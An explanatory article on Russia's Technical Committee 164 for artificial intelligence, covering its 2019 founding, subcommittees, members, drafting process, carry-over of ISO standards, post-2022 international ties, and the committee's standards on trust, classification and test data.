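# Russia's Technical Committee 164 "Artificial Intelligence" and national AI standards

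## What the committee is and who runs it

Technical Committee 164 "Artificial Intelligence" (TC 164) prepares Russia's national standards for artificial intelligence. It also represents the country in SC 42, the subcommittee that writes AI standards for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are universities, software companies, research institutes and state bodies. Rosstandart, the Federal Agency on Technical Regulating and Metrology, created the committee in July 2019, supervises it, and decides whether its drafts become national standards.

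### Standards, committees and the agency above them

A standard sets common terms, characteristics, rules or test methods so that producers, buyers and inspectors understand them the same way. Russia has about 41,500 standards in force, according to Российская газета's *Глава Росстандарта Шалаев* (2026), an interview with Rosstandart's head, Anton Shalaev. Shalaev said that a manufacturer, a seller or a government body can propose a new standard, and called it a myth that the agency starts them itself. Producers, consumers, regulators and scientists are supposed to agree on the text. He also said that the agency sets standards for methods of testing AI, not for the technologies themselves.

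TC 164's work extends beyond testing. One of its recent standards, GOST R 72514, guides organisations in assessing how an AI system affects individuals and social groups, which is closer to management than to testing. It also shows how organisations divide the work of producing a standard. According to the Institute of the Information Society's *National standard GOST R 72514-2026, prepared by IIS, has been published* (2026), the institute wrote the text from its own translation of an international standard, TC 164 submitted it, and Rosstandart published it, with effect from 1 May 2026.

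GOST R marks a Russian national standard. The federal law on standardisation, Российская Федерация's *О стандартизации в Российской Федерации* (2015), sets the rules for making one. A technical committee examines the draft, and Rosstandart approves it for general use. A preliminary national standard, or PNST, goes through the same examination but applies only for a limited period, so that users can gain experience with it before anyone tries to turn it into a full GOST R.

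Both kinds are voluntary by default. Article 4 of the law makes exceptions for defence products under state orders, for products that protect state secrets and other restricted information, for nuclear safety, and for a government list of standards on the organisation of road traffic. Outside those fields, an AI developer can ignore a GOST R without breaking the standardisation law, though another law, a contract or a state programme can require compliance.

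Under Article 11, a technical committee is a form of cooperation between interested organisations. Companies and institutes registered in Russia can join, as can state bodies, local authorities and state corporations. Anyone who wants to create a committee applies to Rosstandart, which has 15 days to decide whether this is possible. Rosstandart then gives others 60 to 90 days to apply to join. The founding decision must specify the members, the structure, the chairman, the responsible secretary and the organisation that runs the secretariat, which handles the committee's administrative work. Rosstandart appoints the chairman and can dissolve a committee that goes a full year without proposing a new or revised standard.

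TC 164 is neither a government department nor a private club. It cannot approve a GOST R. Since an amendment in December 2020, technical committees can themselves approve only technical specifications and reports, a lesser category of document for innovative products. Rosstandart and a state body called the Institute of Standardisation guide and monitor TC 164's work, as Ignatev (2024) explained in a talk at Moscow State University.

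Ignatev also called TC 164 a "mirror" of SC 42. The term is common in standards work. Countries, not companies, vote in an international committee, so each participating country needs a national group to follow the drafts, agree on a position and cast the vote. According to ISO, SC 42 dates from 2017 and the American standards institute ANSI runs its secretariat. SC 42's parent committee decided to create it at a meeting in Vladivostok. Russia set up its mirror committee almost two years later.

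### The founding in 2019

Rosstandart founded the committee by order No. 1732 of 25 July 2019. The members first met on 6 August, and the slides from that meeting, ТК164 (2019), are the fullest account of the founders' intentions. The order gave the secretariat to the Russian Venture Company (RVC), a state-owned investment company. It named Sergey Garbuk of the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a Moscow university, as chairman, and A. A. Lobunov of the Kurchatov Institute, a state research centre, as responsible secretary. It also gave the committee Russia's vote in SC 42 and required it to work with nine existing technical committees.

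The slides open with a short history of AI, in which each slump has its causes. In the 1970s researchers lacked adequate methods and lost their funding; around 1990 they lacked computing power and data. For the boom of the 2010s the founders named three obstacles of another kind:

- **Lack of trust.** Nobody could guarantee how well an AI system would work, its reasoning was opaque, and attackers could fool it with specially altered inputs. That kept AI out of tasks where mistakes are costly.
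- **Difficulty of measurement.** No standard procedure existed for comparing AI systems with each other or with a qualified human operator, so buyers could not tell what they would gain from one.
- **Poor interoperability.** Without common data formats, or common requirements for training and test data, AI systems were hard to fit into existing information systems.

The founders presented all three obstacles as consequences of gaps in technical regulation, as one would expect from a body that writes standards. The list is still a useful guide to what came after, especially the second item. The founders proposed testing an AI system and a qualified operator on the same data and certifying the system if its results met the requirements. Such a test works for tasks with clear right answers, and nearly all the tasks they had in mind were like this. They mentioned medical diagnosis, driverless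 vehicles, the search for forbidden items in X-ray images of baggage, and the detection of dishonest borrowers. The applications did not include general-purpose models that generate text or images, which is unsurprising for 2019. "Risks of loss of control" appears without explanation in a list of six types of AI risk.

The founders also meant to tie the committee to three state programmes: the National Technology Initiative, the state armaments programme, and the "Digital Economy" programme, in which Sberbank, the country's largest bank, led the planning for AI. The armaments programme matters for the legal status of the committee's work because defence is one of the fields in which standards are compulsory.

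### Chairman, secretaries and the missing secretariat

Garbuk has led the committee from the start, though he has changed employers. HSE University reported that he was still its director for research projects when the committee and its Indian partners published white papers on AI testing shortly before the summer of 2024. By December 2025 he was acting director of VINITI, the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for scientific and technical information, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *Yuri Hohlov presented a paper at the XIV International Scientific Conference*. He also chairs Interstate Technical Committee 566, which prepares AI standards for countries in the Commonwealth of Independent States.

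The responsible secretary has changed more often. Lobunov held the post in August 2019, Olga Mironova in March 2022, and Maria Penkova by 7 December 2022. The Institute of Standardisation (Институт стандартизации) described a meeting at which Penkova reported to the members on the plans for 2022 and 2023.

The founding order gave the secretariat to RVC, but it is unclear whether RVC still runs it and, if not, when it stopped and which organisation took over. In May 2020 the Institute of the Information Society's *In Russia, with the participation of IIS, a fundamental national standard* (2020) still described TC 164 as "created on the basis of" RVC. A slide deck of 1 October 2020 also lists RVC as the lead organisation, but next to the entry for the 2019 founding, so it is weak evidence that RVC still held the role that autumn. Accounts of the two 2022 meetings name secretaries, and one also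 names a specialist on the secretariat's staff, T. V. Tolstunova, but neither connects these people to a host organisation.

It is unclear whether VINITI runs the committee's secretariat. Garbuk runs VINITI, which hosted the committee's section of a standards conference in December 2025, but the Institute of the Information Society wrote only that TC 164 organised the section in cooperation with VINITI. Garbuk's position doesn't establish who holds the secretariat either. In the committee's first year, RVC held it, although the chairman came from HSE and the secretary from the Kurchatov Institute. Only a Rosstandart order or a statement from the committee itself would confirm who holds it now.

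### From working groups to subcommittees

The committee began with five working groups, which the founders paired with those of SC 42. Two kept the international names, "Foundational standards" (01) and "Big data" (02). SC 42's group on trustworthiness became "Quality of AI systems" (03), and its group on use cases became "Applied AI technologies" (04). The fifth Russian group covered AI in education, while its SC 42 counterpart covered computational methods. SC 42's overview of computational approaches nevertheless stayed on the Russian group's list of documents.

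Group 01 was to define terminology. Group 03, whose work was closest to safety, was to develop common procedures for confirming that a system works as required, causes no unacceptable harm to users, third parties or the environment, and behaves predictably under stated conditions. Group 04 was to apply such ideas to individual tasks, and outside institutes joined this work early. For instance, the aviation research institute GosNIIAS and St Petersburg's Polytechnic University took on a method for measuring how well software recognises forbidden items in airport X-ray images.

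The plan for 2021 was to replace the working groups with subcommittees, which are more permanent, and Group 02 was the first to become one. A team from Moscow State University had come to the first meeting as the group's initiators (Центр хранения и анализа больших данных МГУ, 2019), and the university became its base. Yuri Hohlov of the Institute of the Information Society led it. His slides, Хохлов's *О деятельности ПК 02 «Данные» ТК 164 и планах на 2020-2021 годы* (2020), describe how the group became a subcommittee. It started on 1 September 2019 with 15 organisations and 32 experts. Rosstandart created the "Data" subcommittee by order No. 1415 of 20 August 2020, and the group became that subcommittee on 8 September. By October it had 37 organisations and 77 experts.

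The other four groups lasted until 3 March 2022. On that day Garbuk asked an extraordinary online meeting to bring the committee into line with GOST R 1.1-2020, the national standard on how technical committees work. The result, as told in the Institute of the Information Society's *Yuri Hohlov and Valentin Padzhev participated in the IV extraordinary meeting*, was the end of groups 01, 03, 04 and 05. Three subcommittees remained, with adjusted membership:

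| Subcommittee | Leader at the March 2022 meeting |
|---|---|
| 01 "Artificial Intelligence in Health Care" | A. V. Vladzimirsky, deputy chairman, of Moscow's centre for diagnostics and telemedicine |
| 02 "Data" | Yuri Hohlov, chairman, of the Institute of the Information Society |
| 03 "Artificial Intelligence in Transport" | S. V. Zhankaziev, chairman, of the Russian University of Transport |

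Three special working groups were to draw up plans for health care, transport and education, which had no subcommittee of its own. V. A. Dziedik, first vice-rector of Volgograd State University, led the education group.

The reform changed the committee's structure. In 2019 the founders had numbered the first three subcommittees to match the groups on foundations, big data and quality, with the industry subcommittees to come after them. In 2022 subcommittees 01 and 03 covered industries. Terminology and the quality of AI systems, which apply to every kind of AI, no longer had a subgroup of their own. The committee kept working on both, presumably with its full membership.

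The March 2022 list is the latest complete one. The "Data" subcommittee was active after that date, and Hohlov still chaired it in December 2025. The committee has also added a regular seminar on the international regulation of AI, which held its fourth meeting on 26 June 2024. Hohlov spoke at that meeting about standards for AI data, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *IIS experts took part in the meeting of the Scientific Seminar* (2024).

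### Who the members are

At the end of 2022 the committee had 63 member organisations, according to *IIS took an active part in the work of the Technical committee*, the Institute of the Information Society's summary of the committee's annual report. This is the latest dated total. For 2019 the founders gave a number of experts, not organisations, with 52 due to take part in SC 42's projects. These experts came from universities, research and design institutes, commercial companies, non-profit organisations and federal agencies, and a few were independent.

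The list of organisations that write the drafts gives a better idea of who matters. The federal budget paid for 46 of the 54 draft national standards prepared in 2022. Their writers were mostly universities: HSE, Moscow State University, Volgograd State University, the electrotechnical university LETI in St Petersburg, the Sechenov medical university, and Moscow's university of geodesy and cartography. The Institute of the Information Society, the Artificial Intelligence Agency and the consulting firm NNK Consulting also worked on them. The other eight drafts were paid for by the organisations themselves, including the internet company Yandex, the software association RUSSOFT, the satellite-navigation association GLONASS/GNSS-Forum, the company Ar Soft, and several universities and institutes.

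Drafting and membership are legally separate, so some of the drafters named above may not be members. In the year for which figures exist, publicly funded scientists did most of the drafting and companies that build AI products for the market did a small share, so the groups in Shalaev's consensus of producers, consumers, regulators and scientists did not contribute equally to the texts.

Smaller companies can reach the committee through an association. RUSSOFT has an official representative in TC 164, Alexey Berezin, who also heads the association's AI committee. That committee's tasks include writing expert opinions on the draft standards that TC 164 circulates, according to RUSSOFT's *Artificial Intelligence Committee*.

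It is harder to judge how much ordinary members see of the decisions. At the March 2022 meeting, O. V. Nikolaenko of the company National Technologies asked the committee to set a procedure for considering membership applications and to send member organisations the voting records on draft standards. The second request suggests that members were not already receiving those records. It is not known whether the committee agreed.

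### Neighbouring committees

AI is used in products and systems that other technical committees already cover, and the standardisation law forbids national standards to contradict or duplicate one another. TC 164 therefore had to define the limits of its remit from the start. Its founders listed a shared topic for each of the nine committees in the Rosstandart order.

| Committee | Topic it shares with TC 164 |
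|---|---|
| 022 Information technology | Interoperability and quality of information systems, big data |
| 026 Cryptographic protection | Robustness and reliability of systems that use neural networks; neural networks for encryption |
| 098 Biometrics | AI methods for biometrics and biomonitoring |
| 159 Blockchain | AI for managing smart contracts |
| 194 Cyber-physical systems | Intelligent control |
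| 355 Automatic identification | Systems that identify and authenticate people |
| 362 Information protection | Anonymisation of personal data, management of consent |
| 461 Technology in education | Intelligent teaching systems |
| 468 Health informatics | Diagnosis and support for medical decisions |

The list separates the committees' work less than it seems to. For example, "big data" is listed as a topic shared with committee 022, but one of TC 164's working groups was devoted entirely to it. The two committees do talk to each other. Sergei Golovin, chairman of 022, spoke at a TC 164 session in December 2022, with slides titled *Стандартизация, цифровая промышленность и искусственный интеллект* (2022).

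The overlap is clearest in personal data. A developer who wants to train a medical model on patient records has to anonymize them or manage the patients' consent. The founders listed both subjects as common ground between TC 164 and committee 362. Another of their slides assigned both to TC 164's own group 02, whose job was to remove the legal barriers to using such data. Committee 362 is concerned with protecting information, while TC 164 wants to make use of it. The overlap had reached the drafting stage by October 2020, when the "Data" subcommittee's plans included a GOST R on security and personal data protection in big-data systems, based on an international standard and due for approval in December 2022.

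## How standards are planned, drafted and carried over from ISO

That big-data security standard was one of four national drafts on the "Data" subcommittee's schedule in October 2020. The federal budget was to pay for all four. Хохлов's slides give the planned dates:

| Draft standard | Drafter | First draft | Final draft | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big data: security and personal data | A research centre of the Russian Academy of Sciences | 1 September 2020 | 15 December 2021 | 15 December 2022 |
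| Big data: how to write a technical specification | HSE | 1 November 2020 | 1 November 2021 | 1 November 2021 |
| Big data: use cases and requirements | HSE | 31 December 2020 | 31 December 2021 | 31 December 2021 |
| Data sandboxes: general provisions | Not yet chosen (tender) | 1 October 2021 | 1 February 2022 | 1 May 2022 |

Some of these dates were nominal. HSE was to deliver two final drafts on the day Rosstandart approved them, which would have left the committee no time to vote. Another slide dated the first draft of the standard on data sandboxes (closed environments for experiments on data) to July 2020, fifteen months before the date in the table. The slowest of the four standards was to take more than two years from first draft to approval.

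### From proposal to entry into force

A proposed standard must first be included in a programme. Rosstandart approves a National Standardisation Programme for each year, and technical committees propose many of its topics. According to the Institute of Standardisation (Российский институт стандартизации, 2023), the 2024 programme covered more than 4,900 documents in all fields, with about 1,900 due for approval that year. Committees had submitted 1,602 new topics. The annual programme also draws on long-term programmes for priority fields, which the standardisation law requires ministries and state corporations to write with Rosstandart. AI has had a long-term programme since 2021.

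The drafter, usually a university or institute, then writes a first version and opens it to public comment. One notice announces that work on the draft has begun, and another announces that public discussion is over. A 2016 order of the Ministry of Industry and Trade governs both notices, according to the Russian Standardization Institute's English-language *Draft national standard* (2016).

Next, the committee's members examine the final draft and vote. *Стандарты для ИИ в финальной стадии*, by Яков Шпунт of the trade publication ComNews, describes one such round. TC 164 had published final versions of ten standards, three on basic terms and seven on medical technology, and members had until 11 May to review two of the terminology drafts. Rosstandart sets the rules for what counts as consensus and forms the commission that hears appeals.

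If the draft passes, Rosstandart approves it, sets its effective date and arranges its publication, so the agency has the final say on every text. It also has some say in which standards are started, because the law lets it decide when the economy needs a national standard based on an international one, although Shalaev denies that the agency starts standards itself.

### The programme for 2021–2024 and its successor

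The government set the target for AI standards before the long-term programme existed. The target appears in *Паспорт федерального проекта «Искусственный интеллект»* (2020), the official plan of a federal project that ran from 2021 to 2024 and was meant to get businesses and citizens using mainly Russian AI technology. Russia was to approve or update at least 111 AI standards by the end of the project, with none due in 2021, 32 in 2022, 40 in 2023 and 39 in 2024. TC 164 had to report on progress every year to Rosstandart and the Ministry of Economic Development.

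The first year was for writing the programme. Российский институт стандартизации (2021) reported that Garbuk presented it in 2021 at an industry conference in Nizhny Novgorod. The drafters revised it in 2022, and the Institute of the Information Society listed the new version's sections. Six general sections covered cross-industry standards, data, information infrastructure, information security, quality and use cases. The others covered road transport, air transport, education, health care, industry, measurement and construction. No section was devoted to generative models.

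Most of the drafts that the federal budget paid for in 2022 were original Russian work. Only seven of the 46 came from international standards, and 17 were new Russian texts. The other 22, the largest group, were "qualimetric" standards, which set out how to measure a system's quality and come with test data. They continued the founders' old concern with measurement.

The committee now follows a successor programme, which runs to 2030 and continues in that direction. In March 2025 the committee's chairman, Garbuk, presented research on managing the quality of AI systems to a working group at the Institute of Standardisation. The research aimed to produce representative quality estimates for systems that use machine learning, and to make certification less laborious. Its main results had already gone into the 2030 programme, according to Российский институт стандартизации (2025). It is unclear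 how many standards the programme calls for.

### Counting the output

Three published totals look as if they belong to one series, but they count different things.

| Date | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 40 | 26 GOST R and 14 PNST approved through TC 164's work |
| End of 2022 | 68 | The national stock of AI standards: those 40 plus earlier ones |
| March 2024 | 76 | 43 GOST R and 33 PNST |

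The March 2024 figures come from Ignatev's talk, and it is unclear which earlier count they continue. If it is 40, the committee added 36 standards in about fifteen months, close to the 40 planned for 2023. If it is 68, the committee added eight. The first seems more likely because Ignatev presented the figures under the committee's name, but he did not say whether they included older standards.

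The programme was nominally on schedule. The target was 72 standards by the end of 2023, and the committee had 76 less than three months later. But the target started from zero in 2021, so any standards approved before 2022 should be subtracted from the 76. The 76 also included 33 that were only preliminary. The target covered standards "approved and updated", so a preliminary standard that later became a full GOST R could perhaps count twice.

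Ignatev's figure is the latest dated total for AI. TC 164 has added standards since then, but without a count for the end of 2024, it is unclear whether the total reached 111. Shalaev's more recent figure of over 700 standards approved between January and August 2026 doesn't settle this, because Российская газета took it to cover everything from red caviar to toys that use AI.

### Russia's vote and Russian experts in SC 42

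The federal project also called for TC 164's representatives to help write international standards, and for those standards to take account of Russian approaches. A country can try to achieve this by voting on drafts and by sending people to write them.

A country can join an ISO committee as a participating member, or P-member, or as an observer. Observers receive the documents and can comment, but P-members are expected to vote at each stage. For example, one of the projects on Ignatev's slides is ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems. Voting on the draft international standard opened on 1 February 2024 and was to close on 25 April. The final text was due in August and publication in December 2024, with August 2025 as the latest allowed date. The published standard is dated 2025, so the project missed its December target.

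Experts sent by national bodies draft the international standards earlier, in SC 42's working groups. In 2020 the "Data" subcommittee was working on ISO/IEC 24668, a framework for managing big-data analytics, and starting on ISO/IEC 5259, a new series on data quality for machine learning. By 2022 Russian experts were working on 23 draft international standards. They came from Moscow State University, Volgograd State University, LETI, the Institute of the Information Society, and an institute of philosophy and law in the Urals.

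That is a broad presence for a subcommittee that had 31 standards in development in March 2024. But it is weak evidence of influence, because taking part can mean editing a whole document or sending in one comment, and the federal project included no measure of whether a text reflected Russian approaches.

### How an ISO text becomes a GOST R

A Russian standard's number shows how closely the text follows its international source. An identical adoption keeps the international number, as in GOST R ISO/IEC 42001. A modified adoption gets a Russian number, followed by the international number in brackets. Drafters of a modified standard can change wording, add national provisions or replace references, so complying with it doesn't guarantee compliance with the ISO text.

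| Russian standard | Source | Prepared by | ISO publication | In force in Russia | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOST R 71476-2024, concepts and terminology | ISO/IEC 22989:2022 | Moscow State University and the Institute of the Information Society | July 2022 | 1 January 2025 | 29–30 months |
| GOST R 72514-2026, impact assessment | ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | Institute of the Information Society | 2025 | 1 May 2026 | 4–16 months |
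| GOST R 72515-2026, transparency taxonomy | ISO/IEC 12792:2025 | Volgograd State University and the Institute of the Information Society | 2025 | 1 May 2026 | 4–16 months |

The terminology standard took the longest to carry over. ISO published the original in July 2022, and Rosstandart issued its order on the Russian version 27 months later, on 28 October 2024. The full designation in the official catalogue, Росстандарт's *ГОСТ Р 71476-2024* (2024), has the ISO number in brackets, which marks the text as modified. The delay matters because other standards take their vocabulary from this one. GOST R 71539-2024, on the life cycle of AI systems, and GOST R 71540-2024, on knowledge engineering, both cite it and are also based on ISO texts.

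GOST R 72514 and GOST R 72515 took at most roughly half as long. The ranges in the table are wide because only the year of the international editions is certain. Both standards have Russian numbers, so they are probably modified too, though the institute's notices don't confirm this. The contents of the impact standard also suggest it was modified. *Yuri Hohlov spoke at the IT&MM 2026 plenary session* (Ершова, 2026) lists one appendix that explains how to use the standard with GOST R ISO/IEC 42001, the Russian edition of the management standard, and a following one that refers to ISO/IEC 23894, on risk, by its international number. The standard also includes a taxonomy of harms and benefits and an assessment template.

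The transparency standard gives developers, customers, auditors and regulators a common vocabulary for describing an AI system. It sorts the information into four layers: the context of use, the system, the model and the datasets. It does not specify how much a developer must disclose. According to the Institute of the Information Society's *National standard GOST R 72515-2026, prepared by Volgograd State University and IIS* (2026), one of its purposes is to provide a basis for later transparency standards for particular technologies and industries.

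Early involvement may explain some of the speed, because a team that already knows the drafts can start translating before ISO publishes. The ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality is one example, though a single series proves little. Russian experts had followed it since it was a proposal. At a TC 164 seminar in June 2024, Andrey Khramtsovsky of the Institute of the Information Society reported in the same talk on the first part of the international standard and on its Russian version, which he described as modified. The Russian version became GOST R 71484.1-2024, with the same year in its number as the original. The seminar also decided that Russia should write a supplement to the series.

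ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known of the adopted texts, covers how an organisation should set up, run and keep improving a management system for AI. ISO (2023) published it in December 2023 and sells it for 225 Swiss francs, but does not offer a Russian version. The Russian edition, GOST R ISO/IEC 42001, keeps the international number and should therefore be identical. Its exact date is less certain, but GOST R 71484.3-2024 already lists it as a normative reference, meaning a document needed to apply that standard. If the Russian edition was in force by the end of 2024, it followed the original by about a year.

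A company that wants recognition abroad may still prefer the original ISO standard. In July 2025 Yandex became the first Russian company to receive a certificate of compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, according to www1.ru's *Russian Artificial Intelligence Meets Global Safety and Ethics Standards* (2025). The auditor, TÜV Austria, assessed how Yandex manages data protection, errors and social risks, but did not test the AI models themselves.

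### After the sanctions of 2022

Western sanctions over the war in Ukraine left American and European experts unsure whether they could still work on standards with Russians. ISO's secretary-general, Sergio Mujica, addressed this in a letter to member bodies on 22 March 2022 (Mujica, 2022). He reported that the American institute ANSI had advised that joint work was permitted if the process stayed open and the information was neither proprietary nor controlled. He also reported that European Commission officials had said informally that experts could take part in technical work with Russians present. Mujica left the legal details to each country or region.

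ANSI's condition is the clearest documented limit, and it directly affects SC 42, whose secretariat ANSI runs. It restricts what Americans can share but does not exclude Russia.

Six months later, at ISO's General Assembly in Abu Dhabi, Shalaev said that Russia was still a full member of ISO and the IEC. He said it had access to all their standards, its experts could join the work online, and it had kept its right to chair committees and run secretariats, the Russian Standardization Institute (2022) reported. Shalaev had reason to play down Russia's isolation, but later ISO records support his claim of membership. Rosstandart is a voting member of ISO/TC 154, the ISO committee for documents and data in commerce and administration. In April 2026 that committee appointed two people to represent it in SC 42, from candidates put forward by the South Korean and Russian standards bodies. Seven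 members voted in favour, twelve abstained and none objected, according to ISO/TC 154's *Appointment of the liaison representatives from TC 154* (2026).

The evidence of Russia's voting membership in SC 42 itself is older and less direct. Rosstandart gave TC 164 Russia's vote in SC 42 in 2019, and in March 2024 Ignatev still described TC 164 as the mirror of SC 42. Russia is therefore likely to have kept its voting membership, but this evidence doesn't confirm it for 2026. For the IEC, the latest evidence is Shalaev's statement.

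Sanctions probably make it harder for Russian experts to get visas, travel to meetings and transfer membership fees, but neither Mujica nor Shalaev mentioned such problems. The twelve members that abstained may have been protesting quietly, or may have had no interest in a routine appointment. Modified adoption is an ordinary practice in many countries. Modified adoptions and home-made translations could also be a way around limits on using ISO's texts, but the institute does not give that reason in its notices.

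### Neighbours, India and BRICS

Russia has meanwhile built up a second set of partners. The closest are the other members of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), which work with it in Interstate Technical Committee 566 (ITC 566). Aleksandr Burak, first deputy head of Belarus's standards agency, said the committee has in practice already settled terms and definitions. It is now working on how to assess the quality of AI systems and on a life-cycle standard based on an international document.

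Belarus plans to introduce 20 to 25 AI standards of its own by the end of 2026, drawing on international practice and Russian expertise, according to Radio Belarus' *Belarus to introduce 20-25 new AI standards in 2026* (2026). It is only an observer in the ISO committee, SC 42, through the company Giprosvyaz, so ITC 566 gives it a say in the text that it does not have in SC 42. Burak did not specify how many of the planned standards will come from Russian ones.

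Other regional bodies have done less on AI. The CIS standards council met in Moscow on 11 December 2025 and approved a joint programme for 2026–2027. That month the standards agencies of the Eurasian Economic Union, the common market of Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, agreed their own plan and discussed why members had not delivered all the standards due from them on time. *Техническое регулирование, метрология и стандартизация* (2025), a digest on the site of a Rostov transport university's library, reports on both meetings without mentioning AI standards. It also reports that experts from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include China, India and Iran, considered forming an AI working group as part of a draft action plan.

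Work with India has gone further. The Russian and Indian team that wrote the white papers on AI testing was preparing its first results for a summer 2024 meeting of standards chiefs from BRICS, the group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. After a pilot experiment, the team planned to open a joint testing laboratory and promote its methods in ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, HSE University reported. It is unclear whether the laboratory ever opened, but the plan shows that Russia treats BRICS partly as a route into the international bodies.

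In August 2026 Rosstandart followed the same route with a proposal for a standard on using AI in metrology, the science of measurement. Reports differ on whether the standard would be international or interstate, the term for CIS standards. Российская газета used "international" in its headline on 10 August but "interstate" in the text. Two days later the news agency Prime (2026), in *Росстандарт выступил с инициативой по ИИ в метрологии*, reported that Rosstandart had made the proposal at a meeting of an ISO subcommittee. The proposal is much more likely to be for an ISO standard. Shalaev said that standards bodies from BRICS countries had given preliminary support, and most of those countries take no part in CIS standards. Their support could help in an ISO ballot, which a proposal must normally win before work on a new standard begins.

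## What the general standards require

The metrology proposal fits with much of TC 164's own work, which is based on the idea that people should trust an AI system because someone has measured how well it performs. The committee's two oldest general standards, GOST R 59276-2020 on trust and GOST R 59277-2020 on classification, took effect on 1 March 2021. They apply across industries, and drafters of narrower standards cite them. For example, a draft on the ethics of AI in health care, included in Ignatev's 2024 talk, lists both among its normative references.

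### Trust as confidence in quality

GOST R 59276 defines trust in an AI system as the consumer's confidence that the system can perform its assigned tasks with the required quality. Where necessary, regulators and other interested parties must share that confidence. A trusted system is one that these people trust. Andrey Chechulin of the St Petersburg Federal Research Centre of the Russian Academy of Sciences quotes both clauses in his slides *От угроз к доверию*.

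Taken literally, this describes a state of mind, so a buyer persuaded by advertising would satisfy it. The link between trust and quality should rule that out. ТК164's founding slides define quality as the degree to which a system's important characteristics meet the customer's requirements in a specific task, and they equate high-quality systems with trusted ones. They also list the future trust standard as a project for a certification institute. So confidence should come from evidence, and it extends only to the task for which that evidence was collected. *The features of using the concept of "trust" in the area of artificial intelligence* (Garbuk, 2020) warns that it is dangerous to use the word loosely for AI in critical tasks.

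The standard sorts the factors that affect quality by life cycle stage, because quality can suffer at any stage. In Chechulin's list of threats, someone can poison the data during preparation, developers can choose a vulnerable software library, and an attacker can swap the test set. The list also includes manipulated inputs that cause errors in the working system and faulty updates that make it worse, both of which a single acceptance test before launch would miss.

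The founders described three ways to secure trust. A developer can manage risks, make the development process transparent, explainable and controllable, or show that the system's results compare well with a human's. Their example of the second was IBM's 2018 idea of a supplier's declaration of conformity. The international report on trustworthiness, ISO/IEC TR 24028, also surveys transparency, explainability and controllability as ways to establish trust, but ISO states that the report does not specify levels of trustworthiness. On the Russian slides, only the comparison with a human leads to a certificate. That suits a buyer who can't inspect a neural network, but the certificate's value depends on the quality of the test.

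A presidential decree of February 2024 defines trusted AI technologies differently, as ones that meet safety standards, respect objectivity, non-discrimination and ethics, and exclude any possibility of harm to people or damage to the interests of society and the state. A program that writes convincing phishing emails could count as trusted under the GOST definition, if phishing is its task, but not under the decree. No useful medical system could meet the decree's requirement to exclude all possible harm. A laboratory can measure whether a diagnostic program reaches a threshold, but it can't prove that harm is impossible.

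Chechulin proposed turning trust into a score. Experts would rate each dataset, model and program from 0 to 2 on criteria such as the owner's record, openness, legal compliance and independent testing. The system's score would combine its worst dataset (D), worst model (M) and worst program (S):

Score = 3 × (w₁D + w₂M + w₃S), where the weights add up to 1.

The maximum is 6, which would allow unrestricted use in critical conditions. He puts chatbots at level 3, for controlled environments only. The averaging is the weak point, because with equal weights, a system with perfect data, a perfect model and software that scores zero gets 3 × (2/3 + 2/3 + 0) = 4, enough for non-critical work. Taking the lowest of the three ratings instead would give zero, a score at which his scale bans the system.

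### The exclusion of general AI

GOST R 59276, the committee's basic standard on trust, doesn't cover "strong" or "general" AI. The exclusion probably mattered little in 2020, when the committee was thinking about X-ray images and driverless cars, but it matters more now. ISO/IEC 22989, the source of Russia's later terminology standard, treats a system as general if it handles a broad range of tasks satisfactorily, and large language models arguably do. On that reading, GOST R 59276 doesn't apply to them.

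A narrower reading reserves "strong" AI for a machine with a full human-like mind. The standard would then apply to a language model, but only one task at a time. A bank could test how well the model sorts customer complaints, but the result would not apply to the model's medical advice. On either reading, the standard provides no way to establish trust in a general-purpose model as a whole, only in particular uses of it.

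### Classifying a system

GOST R 59277 is a 16-page scheme for classifying AI systems and working out which standards they need. The catalogue entry, *ГОСТ Р 59277-2020* (2020), lists the certification institute VNIIS and the company TVportal as the standard's developers.

The founding slides show what such a classification is for. They separate systems that replace a human operator from systems that help with data people handle badly. A system of the replacing kind does a task that a qualified operator can already do well, given enough time, and it works mostly with data that human senses can take in. For the helping kind, the data may have too many dimensions or correspond to no human sense. A speech recogniser in a call centre falls into place as follows:

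| Distinction in the slides | The call-centre recogniser | Consequence for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Marketing and retail | The business sets the required quality |
| Role | Replaces a human operator | A human transcriber can serve as the benchmark |
| Data | Speech, which people perceive directly | People can check the answers |
| Cost of an error | Usually low | A modest threshold may be enough |

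If the same software were used on an ambulance dispatch line, the last row would change completely. Classification by use captures this difference, which is an advantage over classification by technology. But it also has a gap, because there is no human benchmark for any system that does what people can't.

### Test data as a measuring instrument

The founding slides list functionality, safety and predictability as both the quality group's aims and the conditions for a trusted system. They also set a threshold for functionality, such as the ability of a qualified operator. A system is predictable if it meets the functionality and safety requirements, with a stated probability, in all the conditions in which it may operate.

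Predictability is the hardest requirement to assess because nobody can test a system under every condition. Testers have to use a sample and hope that it resembles real operating conditions. Garbuk, Shamina and Yashin (2024), in *Метрологическая модель процесса оценивания функциональных характеристик систем искусственного интеллекта*, compared the test dataset to a measuring instrument. Like a thermometer, a dataset should have a known error, and the size of that error depends on how representative the dataset is. They proposed estimating the error with reference datasets, direct assessment of how representative the test data are, or reference machine-learning algorithms.

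The analogy explains why a bigger test is not always better. If every recording in a speech test comes from a quiet office, using ten times as many such recordings will reduce the random error, but the recogniser will still be untested on a caller in a noisy street.

To determine which conditions testers should vary, Garbuk suggested in *Decomposition Method of Functional Characteristics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* breaking intelligence into elementary functions modelled on those of the human mind. Each class of function would have its own fixed requirements for the variety of test conditions. For the call centre, picking a voice out of noise and working out what the caller wants might be treated as separate functions. Testers could then reuse the requirements instead of inventing them for each product.

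In principle, this approach could also help with general-purpose models, which have too many tasks to list. But it assumes that machines fail in the same ways as people, which is open to some doubt because a language model can solve a difficult problem and then miscount the letters in a word. Testing the functions separately can also miss errors that appear only when a system combines them.

### Which human is the benchmark?

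Vladimir Krylov, a scientific consultant at the software company Artezio, raised a more basic difficulty in Шпунт's report on TC 164's ten drafts, most of them medical. Krylov said that the average doctor worldwide diagnoses cancer correctly about 75% of the time, while at elite clinics the figure can reach 97%. He asked how anyone should decide whether to use a hypothetical AI system that scores 85%.

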